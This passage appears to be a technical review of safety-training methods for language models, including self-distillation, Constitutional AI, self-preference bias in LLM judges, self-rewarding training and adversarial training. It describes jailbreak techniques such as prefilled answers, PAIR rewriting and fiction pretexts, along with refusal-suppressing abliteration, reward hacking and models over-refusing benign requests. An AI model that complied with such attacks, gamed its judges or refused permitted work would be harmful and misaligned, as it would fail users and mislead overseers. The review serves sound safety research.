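The resulting data is on-model but off-policy, like the pirate answers. Lee and colleagues justify it with the same idea as *RL's Razor*. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the original student $\pi_0$ writes an acceptable response, and let $\pi_0^+$ be the student's distribution over acceptable responses alone. Then any policy $q$ that writes only acceptable responses satisfies

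$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\log \alpha + \text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0^+)$$

The $-\log \alpha$ term is unavoidable if $q$ never produces an unacceptable response. The other term is zero only if $q$ keeps the student's own acceptable responses in their original proportions. In the earlier example, $\alpha$ is 0.10, so the unavoidable term is 2.30. A teacher that always explains its refusals adds 1.61, for the total of 3.91 in the table. ThinkSafe doesn't reach the minimum either, because its added instruction makes some kinds of refusal more common than others. Lee and colleagues note that a low KL divergence doesn't by itself guarantee good performance.

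The comparison covered seven Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Average reasoning accuracy rose by about 1 point with ThinkSafe and fell by about 1.5 points with SafeChain. Among the Qwen3 models, the smallest lost the most accuracy with SafeChain. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 45.0% to 39.9% with SafeChain and to 44.0% with ThinkSafe, while Qwen3-8B improved with either method. Among the DeepSeek models, the largest lost the most with SafeChain. ThinkSafe also made every model safer than SafeChain did. On Qwen3-4B, for example, ThinkSafe cut harmful responses to the HarmBench test from 38.2% to 9.6%, whereas SafeChain raised them to 43.7%.

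Qwen3-8B became no safer when trained on data generated without the instruction. For this data, the researchers followed SafeChain's rule of keeping a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes this test only 3% of the time, so the data consisted mostly of prompts that the model already handled well.

### OPSA: a safety instruction that only the teacher sees

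ThinkSafe's answers go stale as training changes the model. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, try to remove this mismatch too. Their method, OPSA, is on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model with a safety instruction in front of the prompt. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every position:

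$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSA}} = \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \text{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c_x, x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The context $c_x$ is a short instruction for the teacher to refuse harmful prompts and respond helpfully to harmless ones. Other developers give the teacher a written constitution instead. The formula uses forward KL, but in the experiments the researchers used an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL.

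In mathematics, a correct solution can guide the teacher, but safety has no such reference, so the quality of the instruction matters a lot. Fu and colleagues chose theirs from 30 candidates. They measured each candidate's "teacher flip rate", which is how often it turned an unsafe response from the frozen model into a safe one. In a test of three instructions with flip rates from 9% to 78%, higher rates produced safer students on all three models.

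Most of the teacher's feedback falls at the beginning of an answer. On 500 harmful prompts, the divergence between the instructed teacher and the original Qwen3-0.6B peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was largest at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks that begin a title. This makes sense because a model that has written "Sure, here are the" will probably write "steps" next, with or without a safety instruction. SFT gives every token in the dataset the same weight, so the few tokens that determine whether a long answer is a refusal each count no more than any of the hundreds of others.

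The table gives each model's safety score, followed by its average score on five reasoning and programming tests. The safety score is 100 minus the average of three rates of harmful answers and two rates of needless refusal. Higher is better for both scores.

| Model | Original | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 / 51.7 | 71.0 / 39.1 | 82.7 / 44.3 | 88.2 / 48.0 |
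| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 / 71.4 | 75.2 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 67.8 | 92.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 / 84.0 | 79.3 / 84.3 | 96.1 / 83.3 | 96.4 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 / 61.2 | 68.3 / 59.8 | 69.2 / 57.6 | 78.1 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 / 73.0 | 78.9 / 69.5 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 93.1 / 71.8 |

Averaged over the five models, the safety tax was 4.5 points with SafeChain, 3.5 with ThinkSafe and 0.4 with OPSA. OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe in reasoning shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.6 without HumanEval, a programming test for which the researchers scored a single answer per problem. HumanEval may also measure something besides reasoning, since SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's score on it by almost 10 points.

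ThinkSafe did worse here than in its own paper, where it had no safety tax on average. Fu and colleagues updated all the model's weights, whereas Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and so limits how much the model can change. The two papers also used different tests.

OPSA was especially good at resisting attacks in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer. None of these attacks succeeded on Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B. Against PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting its request, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

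### When the teacher can't rescue an unsafe answer

In OPSA, the teacher judges whatever the student has written, including the later parts of an answer that is already harmful. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *EOPSA* that the teacher's feedback on those later parts is unreliable. They let an untrained student begin answering a harmful prompt, had the instructed teacher finish the answer, and measured how often the whole answer was safe. This "teacher rescue rate" fell sharply as the student's part grew longer. Teacher models for mathematics have the same weakness when they take over late in a student's solution.

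They also object that the instruction changes the teacher's style as well as its decisions. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence between teacher and student. Of those tokens, 71% were unrelated to safety. They were punctuation, function words, task-specific substitutions, or tokens that both models ranked first but with different probabilities. Training on them teaches the student to write like a model with a safety instruction in its prompt, which is a mild form of learning an unfamiliar style.

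EOPSA addresses both problems. It limits the length of the student's answers and raises the limit only when the teacher can rescue at least 75% of them at the greater length. In the reported run, the limit rose from 128 tokens to 1,024 after 50 updates. EOPSA also trains only on tokens where the teacher turns away from complying, starts to consider the risk or names a danger. For example, the student would write "make" where the teacher would write "check". The table shows the effects of the two changes separately on Qwen3-1.7B, with safety measured as the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely.

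| Training | Safety | Reasoning | Tokens trained per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 62.8% | – |
| Ordinary on-policy self-distillation | 83.5% | 60.5% | 654 |
| With adaptive length | 86.1% | 60.5% | 473 |
| With safety tokens only | 89.2% | 61.2% | 9 |
| With both (EOPSA) | 91.2% | 61.7% | 7 |

Limiting the length made the model safer but did not improve its reasoning. The small gain in reasoning appeared only when the researchers left out the tokens unrelated to safety. The unreliable teacher therefore seems to harm mainly safety, while changes of style account for some of the safety tax. This reading is tentative because the differences in reasoning are hardly larger than the variation between repeated tests. In a related experiment, training on just the first 32 tokens of each answer raised safety from 54.4% to 80.3%, which supports what Fu and colleagues found about early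 tokens.

Liu and colleagues also retested OPSA and ThinkSafe on three models. OPSA was 4 to 23 points safer than ThinkSafe on all three, but it also refused more harmless requests. Its advantage in reasoning mostly disappeared. ThinkSafe scored higher in reasoning on Qwen3-1.7B (60.3% against 59.9%) and Qwen3-4B (74.1% against 73.6%), while OPSA scored higher only on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (65.7% against 64.8%).

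### Off-model text and stale text

SafeChain and ThinkSafe also differ in how their answers were produced and selected, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show how much harm off-model text does. Lee and colleagues ran a better test in which Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B each generated safety data with the same kind of refusal instruction, then trained on the other's data. The models were similar in size, and all the text was fixed before training, so it was equally stale in every run.

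Qwen's reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points, to about 42%, after training on safety data from the DeepSeek model, but by only half a point after training on its own data. The DeepSeek model was a weaker reasoner than the original Qwen, with an accuracy of 54%, yet Qwen ended up well below even that. This is hard to explain except by a mismatch between the two models.

De la Fuente and Conmy kept even the content of the answers roughly constant. GPT-4.1 wrote responses that expressed a trait, such as concern for animals, and then either the student, Qwen3.5-4B, or another model rewrote them to bring out the reasons. Before this training, the student scored about 73% on GPQA-Diamond. Its score fell to between 57% and 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, and to between 67% and 69% after training on its own rewrites. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger Qwen model, lowered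 the score no more than the student's own did.

In these runs, the damage was greater when the text was less probable under the student model, which fits poorly with the weak relationship in the Alpaca experiments. This pattern appeared mainly on GPQA-Diamond. Scores on a general knowledge test showed no clear difference based on who rewrote the text, and mathematics scores fell by similar amounts in each case. The drawback of the student's own rewrites was that they usually instilled the trait less strongly.

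The best evidence on stale text is still from Chen and colleagues, who refreshed a model's answers every epoch in one comparison, but they weren't doing safety training. OPSA uses fresh text where ThinkSafe uses stale text, but it also replaces SFT with feedback from the teacher's full probabilities, and it may have had a better instruction. Any of these differences could account for OPSA's results.

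An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the richer feedback matters. They trained Qwen3-0.6B in four ways and recorded the total time, including any time spent generating data in advance. Their unsafe rate is the average of three rates of harmful answers and one rate of needless refusal.

| Method | Text | Unsafe rate | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | Stale | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
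| ThinkSafe with full probabilities on harmless prompts | Stale | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |
| GRPO | Fresh | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | Fresh | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

Standard ThinkSafe reasoned slightly worse than the methods that use fresh samples. Matching the original model's full probabilities on harmless prompts closed nearly all of that gap, even though the training text was still generated before training began. The experiment used one small model trained with LoRA, so it may not show the harm that pre-generated text does in longer or more aggressive training. A direct test would keep OPSA's teacher, instruction and loss but have the student write all its answers before training begins.

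## Constitutional self-critique: a model revising and judging its own answers

ThinkSafe trains a model on its own text but uses a separate filter to judge that text. In constitutional self-critique, the model also critiques its own answers, and a language model instead of a person decides which of two answers is less harmful. Anthropic showed in 2022 that this could make a model less harmful without any human labels of harm. However, the method can entrench a model's errors, because the model may approve the same errors it tends to write. Recent measurements confirm that this happens, although much of the bias reported in earlier studies was ordinary uncertainty. Information from outside the model, such as written principles, human data or other judges, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

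### The two stages of Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They wrote 16 principles for each stage of training. One principle was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

The supervised stage has four steps:

1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response.
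2. It criticizes its answer according to a principle drawn at random.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the critique. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat, for four revisions per prompt.
4. SFT trains a pretrained model on the prompts and revisions, without the first answers or the critiques. The dataset also includes the helpful model's ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model from step 4 writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained language model, picks the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices and human comparisons for helpfulness train a preference model. The model from step 4 then writes new answers, and the preference model scores them.

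| Text | Who writes it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | The helpful model, from the prompt alone | On-policy for the helpful model, but not used in training |
| Revision | The helpful model, after reading its critique | On-model, off-policy |
| Pairs for the preference model | The model from step 4 | On-policy at first, stale once training changes the model |
| Rollouts | The current model | On-policy |

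The revision is off-policy because the helpful model generated it with a critique in its context, which the deployed model will never have. It is also off-policy because SFT updates a different checkpoint, the pretrained model, so "on-model" is a loose description here.

The supervised stage exists mainly to make good answers common enough for reinforcement learning to sample and reward.

### One exchange through both stages

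In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful model recommends an app with the invented name VeryEasyHack. The model is then asked how this answer is harmful, and it writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When asked to remove the harmful content, it advises strongly against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. SFT then raises the probability of that advice directly after the user's question, without the first answer or the critique in between.

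Suppose the trained model later writes two new answers to the question. Answer A declines, explains why and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. Answer B gives the same warning but then names an app. The feedback model reads both and gives "A" a probability of 85% and "B" 15%. These probabilities become the training target for the preference model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a target of $p$ corresponds to a score gap of

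$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 1.73 here. During reinforcement learning, fresh answers that resemble A therefore earn more than those that resemble B.

When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing between two answers, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the models trained on them gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. To match a label of 99%, the two answers' scores must differ by 4.6, compared with 0.41 for a label of 60%.

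Crowdworkers judged the final models less harmful than models trained with human labels of harm. The final models also explained their refusals, while the others often gave evasive replies. The crowdworkers' instructions favoured such explanations, which accounts for part of the difference in ratings. Too much training made the models harsh or formulaic. Some told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in most replies to hostile prompts, a typical result of optimizing too hard against an imperfect judge.

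### Flaws that the critique misses

Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were usually less harmful anyway. With large models, asking directly for a revision without a critique worked about as well. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the request to remove harmful content. The people who wrote that request assumed that the answer contained something harmful, which is a fair guess when the prompts were chosen to provoke harm.

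A flaw that the model doesn't recognize can survive any number of revisions. Suppose 100 answers contain flaws. In 80 of them, each critique has a 50% chance of spotting the flaw, and the revision then fixes it. In the other 20, the critique never spots it. After four revisions, about 5 of the 80 flaws remain, and so do all 20 of the others. Further revisions would remove only those 5. If training stops revising at this point, SFT makes all of the roughly 25 flawed answers more probable.

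In the reinforcement learning stage, a flaw that the feedback model can't detect produces labels near 50%, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages it. It is worse if the feedback model favours the flaw, because training then makes it more common, as with the overrated cleaning answer.

*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) found two kinds of failure in small models. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to identify harm in their critiques, and some critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama-3.1 often identified the problem but only added a warning, leaving the harmful content in place. All the models still scored fairly well on SafetyBench, a separate safety test, so a model can have the relevant knowledge without using it in a critique. The study also used "abliteration", an edit that suppresses refusals, which lowered scores on knowledge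 and morality tests more for Gemma and Qwen than for the Llama models. This may explain some of the difference between them.

### Measuring self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. The models favoured their own summaries over those by people and other models. GPT-4 could identify its own with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned models to get better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for them increased or decreased accordingly. A news article has no single correct summary, so it is hard to separate bias from a justified preference.

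Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers, and looked at pairs with one right answer and one wrong one. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own mathematics answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But it also chose its own answer in 86% of the pairs where that answer was wrong. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. Long reasoning before the verdict made this mistake less common.

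A judge that can't solve a problem might choose a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. Across repeats of four earlier studies, this uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The table shows the self-preference that remained for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, where a panel of three other models decided which answers were inferior.

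| Judge's parameters | Average probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judges mostly chose at random. The larger judges made fewer mistakes in favour of their own answers, but self-preference accounted for a larger share of the mistakes they did make.

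Self-preference also persists in recent models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight models showed this bias, with or without written criteria. The effect was about half as large for simulated consultations with patients.

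A model can produce this result without recognizing its own text. If it has learned the wrong dose of a drug, it will tend to write that dose and also approve it. Training then rewards the wrong dose whether or not the model recognizes the answer as its own.

The comparison in Constitutional AI differs from these tests because both answers come from the same model. A fixed bonus for the model's own text would therefore cancel out, but a preference for the answer more typical of the model would not, nor would an error the model makes both in writing and in judging. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues in which language-model judges gave higher ratings than human raters did to text that was more predictable to the models.

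Models can favor their own answers even when they judge by precise criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or passing a particular code test. On the code tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, though 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. On the instruction-following criteria, the bias was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that having the judge assess several aspects of an answer in a structured way reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

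### Self-rewarding training

In Constitutional AI, the preference model stays fixed during reinforcement learning. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model to both write and judge answers, so the judge changed as well. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five three times, and the three scores were averaged. The best and worst answers formed a pair for iterative DPO. The pairs stayed fixed within each round, so they became stale as the model changed.

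Over two such rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its agreement with human rankings of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7% without any new examples of judging. But its answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, which decided the win rates, may have favoured longer answers. The model also improved less in mathematics than in other subjects. Yuan and colleagues did not test safety, and they left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own scoring. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a later method called Meta-Rewarding also trains the model on the quality of its judgements, because a judge that stops improving leads to reward hacking.

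*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version, in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the current model as the reference, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the right answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds. If the right answer starts at 40%, its share falls to 4% over the same three rounds. The loop makes a model more consistent, which helps only where its most common answer is already good. This reward depends only on the model's existing probabilities, whereas a judge that applies a written principle can sometimes rate the less common answer higher.

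### Repeated self-training and fresh data

A model can also deteriorate when nobody judges its text. Suppose each round trains a model on 1,000 of its own answers, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being of a certain valuable kind. The chance that a round contains no such answer is $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. After such a round, a model that exactly copied the frequencies in its data would never write that kind of answer again. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes a theoretical result in which a model trained this way eventually produces only one outcome. Sampling at a low temperature speeds up the loss because it removes rare text from each round's data.

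Real models seem to decline more slowly than early experiments suggested, several of which had shown repeated phrases within ten generations of training. In *Break Step*, Liu (2026) traced the rapid loss of variety to sampling software that reused one random seed for every request in every generation. With varied seeds, about 98% of four-word sequences in two small models' text were still distinct after three generations. But over longer runs, three of five models became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high, so those scores alone are a poor warning sign.

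Selecting the best answers in each round can prevent some of the damage, but not if the judge shares the writer's errors. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can amplify false claims by selecting answers that agree with what they have wrongly learned.

Fresh human data can prevent the decline if it arrives in every round and makes up a large enough share. In the example above, if people wrote 100 of the 1,000 answers and still used the valuable kind 0.1% of the time, that kind would return about once every ten rounds, even after the model had lost it. Human data won't restore a behaviour that it doesn't contain. The share needed depends on the task, and some of the studies that Xie and Hu review found that even a small proportion of synthetic text did harm. They also report that adding new data to the original human data works better than replacing the original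 data.

Other models can supply some of the missing variety. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) trained groups of 1 to 16 small models on their pooled output, dividing a fixed amount of data among the models in each group. A single model did best for the first two or three rounds, but larger groups did better after that.

These results apply more to repeated self-rewarding than to Constitutional AI, which fine-tunes on revisions only once and also uses human comparisons for helpfulness. Still, *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) reports signs of collapse in a Llama 3-8B model trained with this method. Harmlessness improved by 40% and helpfulness fell by 9%. The paper attributes the problem to the small model's poor revisions and suggests having a stronger model check them before training.

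### A teacher that reads the constitution

On-policy self-distillation can use a constitution without written critiques. The teacher reads the constitution and scores each token that the student writes. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model. The student became safer but much less helpful. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why they are widely considered abusive, but the trained student began by declining to help.

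The constitution had made the teacher's own answers shorter, more cautious and more alike, and reverse KL trained the student to favor the most common of them. The student's answers shared few words with the constitution, so it wasn't simply copying. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain, as Jin and colleagues did for mathematics, preserved most of the helpfulness but lost most of the gain in safety.

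Wen and colleagues explain the drift with a simplified geometric model, in which safety and expressiveness are two directions with a correlation of $\rho$. A constitution mainly sets a boundary and doesn't specify an answer to aim for. If an answer crosses the boundary by a distance $d$, the push back changes its expressiveness by roughly

$$\frac{\rho\,k}{1-\rho^2}\,d$$

where $k$ is the strength of the push. When $\rho$ is negative, answers become less expressive even if the constitution never asks for brevity. The conclusion depends on assuming a negative $\rho$, so the formula describes the drift better than it explains it.

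COPSD first repairs the teacher with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 5,000 examples that have the constitution in the prompt. For ordinary questions, the target is the original model's own answer, so the teacher learns to keep its usual style while reading the constitution. For safety questions, stronger models write answers under the constitution and AI judges filter them. The original model then rewrites these answers in its own words, and the researchers select a sample whose lengths match those of its usual answers. In the second stage, distillation, the student answers without the constitution while the repaired teacher scores each token.

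The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The win rates are against the original model on BeaverTails-V, a safety benchmark, with two AI judges. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images.

| Training | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 74.8% |
| Constitution-reading teacher, without repair | 64.5% | 25.0% | – |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
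| COPSD | 77.8% | 81.3% | 72.7% |
| COPSD with an added reward model | 84.2% | 75.3% | 72.5% |

GRPO had higher safety scores than COPSD on four of the six safety benchmarks, but on one of them, VLGuard, its score for complying with safe requests was only 51.8%, compared with 94.8% for COPSD. On another model, InternVL-3.5-8B, ordinary on-policy distillation was slightly more helpful than COPSD on BeaverTails-V but somewhat less safe.

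Leaving the model's self-generated examples out of the teacher's training hurt the student's reasoning, lowering its MathVista score to 64.6%, while safety stayed about the same. Training the teacher for five passes of SFT instead of two cut the student's safety win rate from 77.8% to 55.7%.

Wen and colleagues also report that the student outperformed its teacher. But they tested the teacher without the constitution, even though the teacher always had it when scoring the student's text, so the comparison understates what the teacher could do.

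### Whether judging is easier than writing

The main reply to the worry about entrenchment is that judging an answer can be easier than writing one. A model writes one token at a time without revising earlier tokens, so an early "Sure" can lead to a harmful response that the same model would reject after reading it in full. A written principle also gives the model a standard it might not apply unprompted.

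Bai and colleagues tested how well models judge answers, using 438 pairs that the researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Larger models chose the better answer more often, and reasoning step by step improved their choices further. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on human labels. These results show that models can apply human standards to a finished answer, but not that they can catch the kinds of errors they tend to make themselves.

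The revisions give better evidence on that point. A preference model trained on human judgements of harmlessness scored each successive revision as less harmful on average, so the measured improvement did not depend on the revising model's own judgement. However, a separate preference model trained on human judgements of helpfulness gave lower scores as the revisions continued.

Lee and colleagues hypothesize that a model that complies with harmful requests can still identify the harm. ThinkSafe's results are consistent with this, but the instruction given to the model includes a statement that the prompt is harmful. The results therefore show that the model can write a good refusal when told to, which is easier than recognizing the harm on its own.

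Among the 11 judges that Chen, Wei and colleagues tested, those that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging answers to it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. Self-critique is therefore most promising where a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it when answering, and least promising where the model has learned something false.

There is less evidence that the content of the principles matters. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, using more principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores, though principles that discouraged overreaction seemed to make answers less accusatory. A more direct test would be to take copies of a model with a known flaw, give them the same training with a relevant principle, an irrelevant one or none, and have people or an automatic check judge the results.

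## Adversarial training: who writes the attacks and who writes the replies

Adversarial training finds prompts that make a model misbehave, trains the model to respond well to them, and repeats the process. An attacker that adapts to the model has produced more robust models than a fixed set of attacks, but models stay vulnerable to kinds of attack that the attacker never finds. Training on replies the model wrote itself also seems to work better than training on replies from elsewhere, though the evidence is less clear. Outside text does help in teaching a model to recover from a bad start to a reply, because a model that refuses from the first word never writes a bad start to practise on.

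### The loop and its two choices

Suppose a model won't explain how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products, but does explain it when the user claims to be writing a novel. A developer who discovers this adds the request with the novel-writing claim to the training prompts and trains the model to refuse it. The developer also adds harmless requests about novels, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything that mentions fiction. The next round is a search for attacks that still work.

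Developers choose the source of the attacks separately from the source of the replies. "On-policy" describes only the replies, so a model can train on-policy against attacks that are years old.

| | Replies written before training | Replies written by the current model |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks collected before training** | SFT on refusals of known attacks, consistency training | Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attack prompts |
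| **Attacks adapted to the current model** | Training against perturbed prompts with fixed target replies | Training an attacker and a defender together |

The usual way to state the goal is as a minimax objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\max_{x \in A(s)} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\ell(x, y)\right]\right]$$

Here $s$ is a request, $A(s)$ is the set of ways to word it, and $\ell$ measures the harm in reply $y$. For each request, the attacker picks the wording that leads to the most harmful reply. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize this worst-case harm.

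If three wordings of a request succeed 1%, 2% and 60% of the time, the objective uses the maximum, 60%. A developer whose test set contains only the first two would measure at most 2%. Nobody can try every wording, so all methods approximate the maximum, and they differ mainly in how they search for it.

### Gaps in a fixed set of attacks

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that developers search hard for attacks around each training prompt but pay too little attention to which prompts are in the training set. A model that resists elaborate attacks may still comply if someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

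Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), widens the set with a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text given the rest. They gave it a harmful response and had it write prompts likely to lead to that response. It wrote 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, and they kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were training. During training, they also perturbed the vectors that represent each prompt, searching for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes

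$$\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x + \delta) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x + \delta)$$

The update then lowers the same quantity. The perturbation adapts to the current model, while the prompts and both replies stay fixed.

A theorem in the paper gives a reason to want broad coverage. If the loss never exceeds $M$, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation of $\varepsilon$, then the risk measured on its prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the true risk. The theorem gives no assurance about any particular model, because nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ for all of natural language.

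The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 100 harmful behaviours with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Most successful of four other attacks | Diffusion-written prompts | Any of the five | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Perturbations only | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
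| MixAT, the best earlier method | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT's lead comes entirely from the diffusion-written prompts, and the same method produced its training prompts. MixAT did slightly better against the other four attacks. The test behaviours came from a different benchmark, so DAT did generalize to new subjects, but the results are weaker evidence about new kinds of attack. All the methods that used perturbations also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

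The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. Training on 16 prompts per behaviour instead of one reduced the success rate of diffusion-written attacks from 54% to 22%. But training on the 16 least effective prompts left the model more vulnerable than training on the single most effective one.

### An attacker that trains alongside the model

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both attacker and defender. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, has four steps:

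1. The model receives a seed request, which is harmful half the time and harmless half the time.
2. As attacker, it rewrites the request. A harmful request should look innocent and a harmless one should look suspicious.
3. As defender, it replies. Each role reasons privately before writing, and the other role never sees that reasoning.
4. A judge model, WildGuard, labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

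The defender earns reward for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward, plus a bonus for preserving the seed's intent. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win by refusing every request.

Leaving out the bonus, the game has the objective

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

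where $\pi_A$ is the attacker, $\pi_D$ the defender and $r$ the judge's score for the defender. Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe according to the judge. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores 0. A defender that refused everything would therefore average 0, so at equilibrium the defender must average at least that. If some prompt drew a reply that scored below 0, the attacker would gain by always using that prompt, and the players would not have been at an equilibrium.

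The table compares self-play with reinforcement learning on fixed attacks for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Some runs added SFT on the original model's own answers to preserve conversational ability. The second and fourth columns use disguised requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, and the last column shows the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, HarmBench attacks | Harmless requests answered | Win rate |
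|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks with SFT | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play with SFT | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

The defender trained on fixed attacks became almost perfectly harmless against those attacks, but its harmlessness carried over less well to new ones. Self-play used about 50% more training samples, which may explain part of its advantage. Adding SFT restored the win rate but reduced robustness somewhat.

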